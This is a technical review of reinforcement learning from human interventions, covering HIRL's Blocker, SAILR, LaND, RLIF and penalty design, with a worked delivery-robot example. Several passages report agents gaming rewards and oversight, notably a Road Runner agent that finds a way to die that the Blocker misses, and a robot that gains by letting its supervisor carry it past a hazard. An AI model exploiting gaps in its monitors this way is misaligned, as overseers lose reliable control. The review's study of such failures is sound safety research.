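# Learning rewards and values from human interventions in reinforcement learning

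## How interventions enter reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A robot's errors on a pavement can do more harm than errors in a video game, so a person usually watches a learning robot and stops it, blocks what it is about to do, or takes the controls when something is going wrong. Each of these is an intervention. Developers of mobile robots have long counted interventions to measure progress. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, argued that counting alone wastes most of the data's value, because every intervention also marks behaviour that the robot should avoid, and an algorithm can learn from this.

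A reinforcement learning algorithm works with numbers, so someone has to decide what number should represent an intervention, whether it should be positive or negative, and which step of the robot's run to assign it to. These choices determine what the robot learns, and some of them teach it behavior nobody wanted.

### States, actions and values

The *agent* is the learner, and the *supervisor* is the person or program that watches it and can intervene. At each time step, the agent is in a *state* s (for a mobile robot, perhaps a camera image and a speed), takes an *action* a (a steering angle), receives a number r, the *reward*, and arrives in a new state s′. The agent's *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward.

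Later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of waiting, so the algorithm maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds only 0.25 to the return. When γ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

An engineer usually writes the reward function by hand, which is hard to do well. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe a boat-racing agent that collected the most reward by hitting targets along the course instead of heading for the finish. A reward for doing the job itself is called a *task reward*. Interventions are appealing partly because they might replace a task reward when nobody can write a good one.

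The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of rewards to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and the function that holds the estimates is the *critic*. Q-learning, a method that goes back to Watkins and Dayan in 1992, corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

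The first two terms in the bracket are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Their sum is the target, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. This update is called a *backup* because it carries value from a later state back to the action that led there.

The maximum in the formula limits how far a penalty spreads. If an action earns −1, its own Q-value drops at the next update. The Q-value of the action before it need not drop, because the formula uses only the best action in s′, and that action is still good if the agent could have avoided the penalty there. The penalty lowers earlier Q-values only when s′ offers no good alternative. A car or a robot arm has a continuum of actions, however, so taking a maximum over all of them is impractical. Robot methods therefore often train a second network, the actor,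 to choose actions, and use the Q-value of the actor's choice in s′ in place of the maximum. A penalty can then spread to earlier actions for as long as the actor keeps choosing the bad action.

Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about the best policy from actions that another policy chose. An on-policy method learns values for the agent's current policy, so it needs fresh data from that policy. Off-policy algorithms usually keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps (s, a, r, s′) that they sample repeatedly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, traces this to Lin in 1992. Both features suit interventions. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, chose an off-policy algorithm because their data mix the agent's own actions with a supervisor's possibly poor ones. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*,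 give the more practical reason that a supervisor's time is expensive and old data should not be wasted.

### Three forms of intervention

An *emergency stop* ends the run without showing the agent a better action. Pronovost and colleagues model it with an *intervention strategy*, a function φ(s, a) that gives the probability of an intervention when the agent takes action a in state s. For a very strict supervisor, φ = 1 for every action except the best one. For a supervisor who guards against a single accident, φ = 1 for one action in one state and 0 everywhere else. In both cases, the log records the state, the action, the next state and an *intervention flag* for each step. The flag records whether an intervention happened, and an intervention means that the behaviour should not continue.

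Kahn and colleagues collected a similar log from a real robot. A person with a remote control followed a small wheeled robot along sidewalks and switched off its autonomy when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. Every half metre, the system saved the camera image, the steering action and whether the person had switched off autonomy. Over six hours and 17.4 km, it recorded 34,800 data points and 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. After each disengagement, the person drove the robot back onto the sidewalk only to reset it, and the method did not copy that manoeuvre.

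A supervisor can also step in between the agent's choice of action and its execution. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch agents play three Atari games, slowed down so that the person could keep up. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it (the *overridden action*) and sent a safe one to the game instead (the *corrective action*). The agent then chose again at the next step. To the agent, the overridden action appears to have led to the corrective action's outcome, and Saunders and colleagues note that frequent blocking effectively changes the rules of the game. They logged each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on that log replaced the person as supervisor.

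In a *takeover*, the supervisor controls the system for one or more steps. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the driver in a car experiment took over by turning the steering wheel and handed control back with a button. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), the supervisor of a simulated drone held down a joystick trigger for as long as the correction lasted.

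Takeovers can leave the most detailed log, though the amount of detail depends on the system. Goecks and colleagues stored the states and the supervisor's actions. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, also recorded what the agent would have done at each of those steps. But only the supervisor's action ran, so their log contains the state that followed it and not the state that the overridden action would have led to. A backup needs a next state, so Peng and colleagues could not simply give the overridden action a reward of −1 and let the algorithm proceed. Trying the action to find out where it leads may be exactly what the supervisor wanted to prevent. Other systems separate the two actions less clearly. In one mode of the robot-hand system in *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), the supervisor's input adds small corrections to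 the policy's command, and the log records the combined action that the robot carried out.

In every case, the flag marks when the supervisor reacted, which is after the mistake. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that human feedback may refer to one state or to a sequence of states. Working out which earlier action caused the problem is called *credit assignment*, and it remains difficult even if every flag is recorded perfectly.

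### Copying the corrections

The older way to use a takeover is *imitation learning*, which uses no reward and trains the policy to reproduce what a supervisor does. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, a person demonstrates the task, and the algorithm fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs, for instance by minimising −log π(a | s) over them. The resulting policy often serves as the *prior policy*, from which later learning starts.

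A policy trained by behavioral cloning learns only from states that the demonstrator visited, so one mistake can take it to an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy with error probability ε on the demonstrator's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that allows 100 mistakes, one at every step.

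Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The agent runs its own policy, an expert labels every state it visited with the action the expert would have taken, and the algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier ones and retrains. This cycle repeats, so the policy trains on the states it actually reaches. The extra loss grows as uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is now the error rate on those states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, u grows with T and DAgger loses this advantage.

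DAgger is awkward for human supervisors, who have to say what they would do while the learner drives or while control switches back and forth. Kelly and colleagues argue that this spoils the supervisors' labels, because people steer well only when they feel the results of their steering. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the supervisor decides when to take over and keeps control until the danger has passed, and the algorithm learns only from the supervisor's actions during those stretches. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, while behavioral cloning had one collision and six road departures, and DAgger had one of each. The researchers note that there was too little driving for statistical significance.

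HG-DAgger trains the policy on the supervisor's steering but not on the decision to take over. Kelly and colleagues did use the moments of takeover for another purpose, to set a danger threshold. They measured the agent's "doubt", the disagreement among several copies of its network, whenever the supervisor stepped in, and averaged the last quarter of these readings to get the threshold. In simulation, runs that began above the threshold had about twelve times the collision rate of runs that began below it. Some of this difference must be due to the doubt measure itself, but the result still suggests that the moment of a takeover holds information about danger.

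Copying also makes the agent depend on good corrections. It can work well when the corrections are good. Goecks and colleagues used demonstrations followed by takeovers to teach a simulated drone to land, and got better landings with 32% less data on average than with demonstrations alone. But Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A policy that copies this learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations. Poor corrections are not rare, either. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks and found that their corrections were worse, on average, than human demonstrations.

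Some imitation methods do use the decision to intervene. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) trains a function that gives better actions lower scores. Actions that the supervisor allowed without intervening must score below a threshold, the agent's last actions before a takeover must score above it, and the supervisor's own action must score lower than any alternative in the same state. With about one minute of supervisor control, the method learned from scratch to avoid collisions in a driving task. However, it uses no reward and does not back up values from later states to earlier ones. It therefore marks a fixed stretch before each takeover as bad, but not the earlier actions that made the takeover likely.

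### Four conversions

Once an intervention has been turned into a number, reinforcement learning carries its effect back to the values of earlier steps. The simplest such number is an *intervention penalty*, a negative reward given because an intervention happened. Saunders and colleagues replace the game's own reward with this penalty whenever the person blocks an action. Luo and colleagues use no other reward, giving −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Peng and colleagues use no rewards and instead train the critic directly on a *proxy value*. Teegavarapu and colleagues reward the steps under human control, in addition to giving a reward for the task.

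| Conversion | What the algorithm receives | What the log must hold | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the flagged step | A negative reward for the action that led to the intervention | The flag and its timing | Saunders and colleagues; Luo and colleagues; Pronovost and colleagues |
| Value label | A high Q-value for the corrective action, a low one for the overridden action | Both actions | Peng and colleagues |
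| Bonus on human-controlled steps | A positive reward for each step of a takeover | Who was in control at each step | Teegavarapu and colleagues |
| Term added to a task reward | The task reward plus a penalty or bonus | The flag and a task reward | Teegavarapu and colleagues |

The rows overlap because a penalty or bonus can be used alone or added to a task reward. They also conflict, since a takeover lowers the agent's total reward under the first conversion and raises it under the third, even when the supervisor does the same thing for the same reason.

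### The delivery robot

An invented example helps compare the conversions. A delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9 has to bring a parcel to a door, and it has three options. It can take a short route past a ledge it might fall from, where the supervisor steps in. It can take a safe route, which needs ten steps and draws no intervention. Or it can stand still, which also draws no intervention but doesn't deliver the parcel.

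The states are the robot's positions along the two routes, and the actions are moving and waiting. The supervisor at the ledge may stop the robot, block its next move or drive it for a few steps. If a method uses a task reward, the robot receives it at the door. The ledge is the hazard, but the intervention flag records only that the supervisor stepped in.

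## Penalising actions that a supervisor blocks or stops

When a supervisor blocks a bad action, the agent avoids one accident but may propose the same action again. A penalty should teach it not to. Saunders and colleagues combined blocking and penalties in a scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). The supervisor blocks only catastrophic actions and allows those that are merely poor. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian even once. Nobody has to write down what counts as a catastrophe, because the supervisor's blocks define it.

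When the agent proposes a catastrophic action a in state s, the supervisor sends a corrective action a* to the game instead. The game moves to the state s′ that results from a*, but the agent receives a penalty r* instead of the reward R(s, a*) for that action. When the supervisor allows an action, the agent receives the game's ordinary reward. A classifier, the *Blocker*, later takes over from the human supervisor and continues to block and penalise actions for as long as the agent runs.

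### What the agent learns about a blocked action

The learning algorithm therefore receives the record (s, a, r*, s′), which pairs the agent's action with the state that the supervisor produced. For an agent that uses Q-learning, the target for the blocked action is

r* + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

If the agent had chosen a* itself, the target would have been R(s, a*) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). The blocked action's target has the same second term, so the blocked and corrective actions differ in value by exactly R(s, a*) − r*. Neither target reflects the accident that the supervisor prevented.

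Penalising the blocked action does little harm when the agent can take a* itself. Any penalty below R(s, a*) makes the blocked action the worse of the two, although a noisy critic may fail to distinguish them if the gap is small. The penalty causes problems when the supervisor can do something that the agent cannot.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the fork between its two routes, and reaching the door gives a task reward of 1. The robot can only move along a route or wait. When it moves towards the ledge, the supervisor blocks the move and shifts the robot past the ledge to a spot three steps from the door. That spot has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, so the blocked move has a value of r* + 0.9 × 0.81 = r* + 0.729. The ten-step safe route has a value of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387. With a penalty of −0.1, the robot does better by heading for the ledge every time (0.629) and letting the supervisor move it past.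 The safe route is better only if the penalty is larger than about 0.34.

In two of their three games, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty so high that no later reward could make up for a catastrophe. The penalty exceeded the best return of an unsupervised agent by 46 in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. They could not set such a penalty in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm they used there clipped every reward to +1 or −1.

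The corrective actions were also ones the agent could have chosen. In Pong, the Blocker replaced a catastrophic move with "up", and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's move but removed the shot. In Road Runner, it didn't substitute another action, so the agent received the penalty and had to choose again. The Blocker always left at least one action available.

### The Atari experiments

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined their own. In Pong the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. They picked catastrophes that the supervisor could avert at the last moment by changing one action. Losing a point in Pong would not meet this condition, since the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. This choice makes it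 much easier to penalise the right action, because the action that the supervisor blocks is also the one at fault.

After human supervision ended, the Blocker, a small image-recognition network, took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full game speed. It scored each proposed action and blocked those above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold to avoid missing catastrophes and accepted some unnecessary blocks, because a missed catastrophe is much worse.

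Without supervision, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, HIRL cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 50.

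An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed. Agents in this game can learn to die at the right moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. This Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few frames like these to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

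Saunders and colleagues repaired the Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and then retraining it, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. But the failure shows a weakness in penalising blocked actions. The agent is penalised only when the Blocker detects a catastrophe, so a death that the Blocker misses brings no penalty and, in this game, earns points. Ordinary trial and error will then lead the agent to find and repeat the actions that the Blocker wrongly allows.

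### Why the penalty alone did not keep agents safe

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large enough penalty eventually makes blocking unnecessary. A person blocked a baseline agent's catastrophes at first, and from then on the agent received the penalties but nobody stopped its actions. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised agent, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

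They looked for the reason in Pong by counting how often an agent under HIRL still attempted a catastrophe. Two things could explain the attempts. The agent chose its actions partly at random, and its network was still learning. Switching each of these off separately gave four cases:

| How the agent chose actions | Network still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
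| Partly at random | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly at random | No | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 (0) |

While learning continued, removing the randomness raised the rate to about one attempt in 13 episodes. Stopping the learning lowered the rate with or without the randomness. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things (the term is unrelated to the catastrophes in these games). A network uses the same weights for all states. Once the agent keeps away from the bottom of the screen, its new data no longer contain the penalty, and updates for other situations gradually overwrite what it learned there. The agent then has to try the forbidden move again to relearn how bad it is.

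Long after the Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Freezing the network therefore makes the agent safe only if it happens when that probability is low. Storing old penalties may not solve the problem either, since the baseline Space Invaders agent had a replay buffer of a million steps and still did not reach zero catastrophes. However, that agent's penalty was also clipped, and Saunders and colleagues tested the forgetting explanation only in Pong, so the cause in Space Invaders may be different. HIRL addresses the problem by keeping the Blocker running permanently.

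### What the labels cost

The Blocker needs examples of catastrophes, and the supervisor has to sit through everything that happens between them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

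The total was this low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. After 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples to teach it one very simple rule would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days. Some catastrophes are also hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges it can fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising it would take a year or more.

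The penalty adds to the time needed by changing where the agent goes. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went under the other two, so the log held almost no examples of shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for these examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right instead.

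In a follow-up, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to make better use of each hour of supervision by changing how the agent explores. They first let a planner explore two small grid worlds, using a learned model of what each move does, while a person blocked moves into fire or water. They compared the resulting Blocker with one trained on the moves of an ordinary trial-and-error agent. After 750 supervised steps in the water world, the planner's Blocker agreed with the person on 85% of test cases, compared with 55% for the other Blocker.

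Safety, however, depends on how many bad moves a Blocker catches, and the two hardly differed on this. Averaged over four training set sizes, the planner's Blocker caught 98% and the ordinary one 98.5%. The planner's Blocker did better on false alarms. The published percentages imply that, at 750 steps, it stopped about one in five safe moves, while the ordinary Blocker stopped nearly nine in ten. A Blocker that stops almost everything will miss very few bad moves, but the agent can't learn much under it, and every false alarm penalises an action that was fine.

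With Blockers trained on 1,000 steps, the planner-based agent entered the water 22 times during training and the ordinary agent 157 times. Without any Blocker, the counts were 100 and 188, so planning accounts for part of the gap.

### Ending the run at the intervention

HIRL gives a blocked action the value of the safe state that the supervisor produced. One way to prevent this is to treat the intervention as the end of the run, even though the robot carries on. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) built the SAILR algorithm on this idea and proved a guarantee for it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*.

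The supervisor in SAILR is a program with a fallback policy μ, for instance one that brakes the robot to a halt. For each proposed action the program estimates D(s, a), the discounted probability of an accident if the agent takes a now and μ controls the robot from then on. D(s, μ) is the same estimate if μ takes control at once. The program intervenes when

D(s, a) − D(s, μ) > η

where η is a threshold. It therefore ignores danger that μ could not have removed anyway and reacts only to danger that the proposed action adds.

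The agent learns in a *surrogate decision process*, a copy of the real environment with one additional state, s†, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. Actions that the program allows have their usual rewards and next states. An action that triggers an intervention gives a reward of −1 and leads to s†. To collect this data, SAILR runs the real robot until μ takes over, cuts the record at that point and adds the −1 and s†, so the agent's data doesn't include what μ does next.

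A blocked action is now worth −1, however good the state that μ reaches. For the delivery robot, the value of the blocked move falls from r* + 0.729 to r*. The safe route is still worth 0.387, so even a tiny penalty is enough to make it the better choice.

The one condition is that the program must leave the agent an allowed action in every state where it blocks something. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions with this property *partial*, and they show why it matters with a small example. From state 1 the agent can move to state 2 and earn 1, or to state 3 and earn nothing, and in state 2 the program blocks the only action there is. Moving to state 2 is worth 1 + γR, where R is the penalty, a negative number. With γ = 0.9, the agent will move there unless the size of the penalty is greater than 1.11. If the block comes 20 steps after the reward instead of one, the size must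 be greater than 8.2, and after 50 steps, greater than 194. No fixed penalty is large enough for every such case, and very large penalties make the learning unstable.

SAILR's rule is always partial, because the least dangerous action in a state cannot be more dangerous than whatever μ would do there. The Road Runner rule that always left one action open is also partial. A human supervisor's rule is not guaranteed to be. If the supervisor notices the ledge only when the robot can no longer avoid it, they will block every move the robot has left, and the penalty then has to outweigh all the reward that the robot collected on the way.

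The guarantee concerns what happens when the trained policy runs without the supervisor. Suppose the learning algorithm has found a policy whose return in the surrogate process is within ε of the best possible. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of −1, two bounds hold in the real environment:

loss of return ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

discounted probability of an accident ≤ D₀ + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ) + ε

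The first bound limits the loss relative to any comparison policy, and P is the (discounted) probability that this policy would trigger an intervention. If the best policy often passes through situations that the program blocks, the agent may never find it, so a cautious supervisor can reduce performance. In the second bound, D₀ is the estimated danger of letting μ control the robot from the start, and σ is how much the estimates may err towards optimism. When σ, η and ε are small, the trained policy is nearly as safe as the fallback.

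However, the bound is useful only when these numbers are very small. All the main experiments used γ = 0.99, which makes 1/(1 − γ) equal to 100, so a threshold of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound. Because the bound is on a probability, it then rules nothing out. Wagener and colleagues used thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 in several of their runs, so the evidence for those policies comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

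The experiments tested SAILR on two simulated robots. In the first, a point robot earned reward for driving fast round a circle but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In the second, a running robot called the half-cheetah earned reward equal to its forward speed but had to keep one of its links within a range of heights. On the half-cheetah, SAILR broke the safety limit orders of magnitude less often during training than methods that treat safety as a constraint on the optimisation, and its final policies performed about as well as those of CPO, one of these methods.

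The half-cheetah experiments also tested the partial condition. A supervisor that looked one step ahead allowed no violations in training, but the policies trained under it were consistently unsafe once it was removed. Policies trained under a supervisor that planned 16 steps ahead stayed safe. Wagener and colleagues think the one-step supervisor often stepped in when the robot had no acceptable action left. The effect of varying the penalty supports this explanation. Any nonzero penalty was enough for the agent to learn to be safe under the 16-step supervisor, while the one-step supervisor required a fairly large one. The absence of violations during training is therefore poor evidence that the agent has learned anything from the interventions.

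### Learning from stops without a penalty

A robot can also learn to steer from a supervisor's stops without a reward function. LaND, which Kahn and colleagues trained on their sidewalk log, combines a predictor with a planner. The predictor is a network that takes the current camera image and a sequence of H future steering actions. For each step, it estimates the probability d̂ that the person will have switched off the robot's autonomy.

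When a logged run ends before H steps, Kahn and colleagues fill the rest of the training sequence with random actions and mark each one as disengaged. This teaches the network that a stopped robot stays stopped whatever it does, the same assumption that SAILR makes with its state s†. Because disengagements are rare in the log, they also make half of the sequences in every training batch end in one.

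To drive, the robot compares thousands of steering sequences and looks for the one with the lowest cost

Σₕ ( d̂ₕ + α ‖aₕ − g‖² )

where g is the desired heading at a junction and α sets how much it counts. The robot carries out the first action and then plans again. The test routes had no junctions, so α was 0 and the robot simply minimised predicted disengagements. It could not do this by standing still, because LaND chose only the steering. A disengagement early in a plan costs more than a late one, since all the steps after it count as disengaged too.

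LaND has no critic and no value backups. It learns directly which steering tends to come before a stop. This attributes the stop to the last H steps together, so no one has to identify which step caused it. However, the robot can't take account of anything more than H steps ahead.

On 2.3 km of sidewalk that was not in the training data, the robot covered an average of 87.5 m before a disengagement with LaND, 13.4 m with behaviour cloning, and 2.0 m with a reinforcement learning method whose reward was −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise. The last result is weak evidence against penalties, because Kahn and colleagues trained that method on a fixed log, whereas its designers had let it gather its own data as it learned. Kahn and colleagues also note that they could not replicate the method exactly. In a further test, LaND improved from 101.2 m to 218.3 m after training on new data from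 a 1.3 km stretch. The second measurement used the same stretch, so some of the gain may be familiarity with the route.

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that did so poorly in that comparison, but used a different reward. At every step the car received a reward equal to its forward speed, and the run ended when the safety driver took control. There was no penalty for the takeover, but the car lost the reward it would have earned by driving on. The discount factor was 0.9, so at a steady speed v the reward still to come after any step is 0.9v + 0.81v + … = 9v. A takeover therefore loses the car as much reward as nine steps of driving. This reward would give the delivery robot no incentive to stand still, because standing still earns nothing.

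Kendall and colleagues describe the reward as the distance driven before the driver intervenes. This is only roughly true because of the discounting, which makes a metre covered 22 steps from now count about a tenth as much as a metre covered now.

They tested it on a two-seat electric car with a single camera, on 250 m of private road. Driving straight ahead at constant speed led to a takeover every 22.7 m. After 35 training runs, which took 37 minutes, a policy that used the raw camera image needed one takeover over the full 250 m. A policy that used a compressed version of the image needed none after 11 runs, which took 15 minutes. These are the best results for each version, and the car trained and tested on the same road.

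The safety driver sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, usually because someone else wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues gave the driver an "undo" command for such cases, which discarded the run and restored the network to its state before the run. Without this command, the car would have lost future reward even when its steering was good.

They also point out two weaknesses of the reward. A car that earns reward for distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. And as the car improves, takeovers become rare and the training signal weakens, just as the careful Pong agent gave its supervisor almost nothing to label.

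## Using the moment of a human takeover as the only reward

Kendall and colleagues rewarded their car for its speed, so a takeover reduced the reward it could earn. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) has no task reward, and the robot's only reward signal comes from the moments when a supervisor takes over. Luo and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, argue that for many tasks it is easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A supervisor who steers clumsily may still know when the robot is going wrong. RLIF takes its reward from that supervisor's decision to step in, whereas HG-DAgger copies the steering.

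### Labels and training data

The robot runs its current policy while the supervisor watches. If the supervisor takes over at step t, the transition just before, (sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ), gets a reward of −1. Every other transition gets 0, including those under the supervisor's control. A takeover can last several steps, and a run can contain several takeovers. After each round of runs, an off-policy algorithm trains the policy on all the data collected so far.

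A policy's return is therefore minus the discounted number of takeovers it causes, and the best possible return is 0. This avoids two problems with Saunders and colleagues' scheme. The designer doesn't have to work out how large the penalty must be to outweigh the other rewards, because there are none. And the delivery robot can't gain by letting the supervisor carry it past the ledge, because there is no reward on the other side. But discounting means that a late takeover lowers the return less than an early one. With γ = 0.99, a takeover 100 steps away lowers it by only 0.37.

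Luo and colleagues trained the robot with RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), changing only the rewards in its data. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) designed RLPD in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* for robots that start with some recorded experience. It draws half of each training batch from the older recordings and half from the robot's new runs. It also limits the critic's estimates for actions missing from the data, which could otherwise be far too high. In RLIF, the older recordings are demonstrations with a reward of 0 at every step.

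### How far the blame travels back

Suppose that the delivery robot's short route starts with a flat stretch and then goes down a ramp to the ledge. On the flat stretch the robot can still wait or turn back, but on the ramp it can only roll. At the bottom the supervisor takes over and drives it past the ledge. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning arrives at these values:

| Step in the log | Reward | Q-value |
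|---|---|---|
| Fork: robot moves to the flat stretch | 0 | 0 |
| Flat stretch: robot moves onto the ramp | 0 | −0.81 |
| Top of the ramp: robot rolls | 0 | −0.9 |
| Foot of the ramp: robot rolls to the ledge | −1 | −1 |
| Ledge: supervisor drives past | 0 | 0 |

Every action on the ramp ends in a takeover, so the backup passes the penalty to the step before. On the flat stretch, the robot could have waited, which is worth 0, so the backup passes 0 to the fork. The penalty therefore reaches back only as far as the last step where the robot had a safe alternative.

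Pronovost and colleagues prove a general version of this. If at least one policy avoids all interventions, the policies that do so are exactly those that never choose an action that makes an intervention unavoidable, even if that action has never drawn one itself.

This is useful when the supervisor reacts late. The robot's mistake was to enter the ramp, two steps before the penalised step, and RLIF learns this without anyone labelling the mistake. HG-DAgger would have learned only how to drive past the ledge. At the fork, however, the flat stretch, the safe route and standing still are all worth 0, so nothing in the rewards favours delivering the parcel.

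RLPD trains an actor, so the penalty spreads further back while the actor still chooses badly. If the robot enters the ramp 80% of the time when it reaches the flat stretch, going there from the fork is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × (−0.81) ≈ −0.58. Early in training, some of the penalty therefore reaches the fork, and the robot may switch to the safe route. Once its policy on the flat stretch improves, the value of going there returns to 0, but the robot has no incentive to switch back. Its choice among equally good options can thus depend on the order in which it learned things.

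### A supervisor with separate judgement and skill

For their simulations, Luo and colleagues needed a program that decides when to intervene. They gave it an expert policy π_exp, which chooses the corrective actions, and a reference value function Q_ref, which estimates how good any action is for the real task. In state s, where the agent would take the action π(s), the probability of an intervention is

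β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

1 − β otherwise

The supervisor usually steps in when the expert's action beats the agent's by more than δ, so a small δ describes a strict supervisor. With β = 0.95, the supervisor misses 5% of the bad steps and takes over needlessly on 5% of the good ones. Even a perfect policy would then trigger a takeover about every 20 steps. If these false alarms are equally likely everywhere and runs are equally long, they lower the value of all good policies equally, so they do not change which one is best.

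The model separates judgement from skill, because a person may see that a robot is doing a task badly without being able to do it themselves. In practice, Luo and colleagues had the supervisor object if the agent's action was worth less than about 97% of the expert's.

Such a supervisor has far more information than a person who guards a ledge. Let Q_ref be the delivery robot's true task value, which is 0.387 at the fork if the robot takes the safe route. Waiting there for one step reduces the value to 0.349, which is less than 97% of 0.387, so the supervisor takes over with probability 0.95. Standing still now draws interventions, so RLIF's reward favors delivering the parcel, but only because the interventions depend on Q_ref, which already includes the task reward. If the supervisor guards against only one hazard, RLIF can avoid every intervention and still fail the task, as Pronovost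 and colleagues found.

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid where the robot had to follow one route from corner to corner. They calculated the values exactly from the data instead of training a network. After 20 rounds of five intervention trajectories each, the learned policy matched the best policy along the whole route, though the robot never received the task reward. But that reward was worse everywhere off the route, so a value-based supervisor had reason to intervene as soon as the robot left it, and such informative interventions nearly specify the route.

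### The bound on lost reward

Luo and colleagues also bound how much task reward a robot can lose by learning from interventions alone. Let V*, V_ref and V_exp be the expected returns of the best policy, the reference policy (whose values are Q_ref) and the expert. Let V_RLIF be the return, in true task reward, of a policy that maximises RLIF's reward. Then

V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

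ε is how often the learned policy's action differs from the reference policy's or from the expert's, whichever is more frequent, in the states that the learned policy visits. A policy that avoids interventions loses at most δ at each step where it departs from the reference policy, and these losses add up to at most δε/(1 − γ) over a discounted run. The same bound holds for the expert, so the learned policy is at most this much worse than the better of the two.

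For DAgger, Luo and colleagues derive

V* − V_DAgger ≤ V* − V_exp + δε′ / (1 − γ)

where ε′ counts only departures from the expert. They conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions. This doesn't follow, because both results are upper bounds. If one method is sure to lose no more than 10 points and another no more than 20, the first may still lose 8 and the second 1. Even the bounds are not always in the stated order, since ε is the larger of two frequencies and ε′ is one of them. Where the reference policy is no better than the expert but acts differently, RLIF can have the worse bound.

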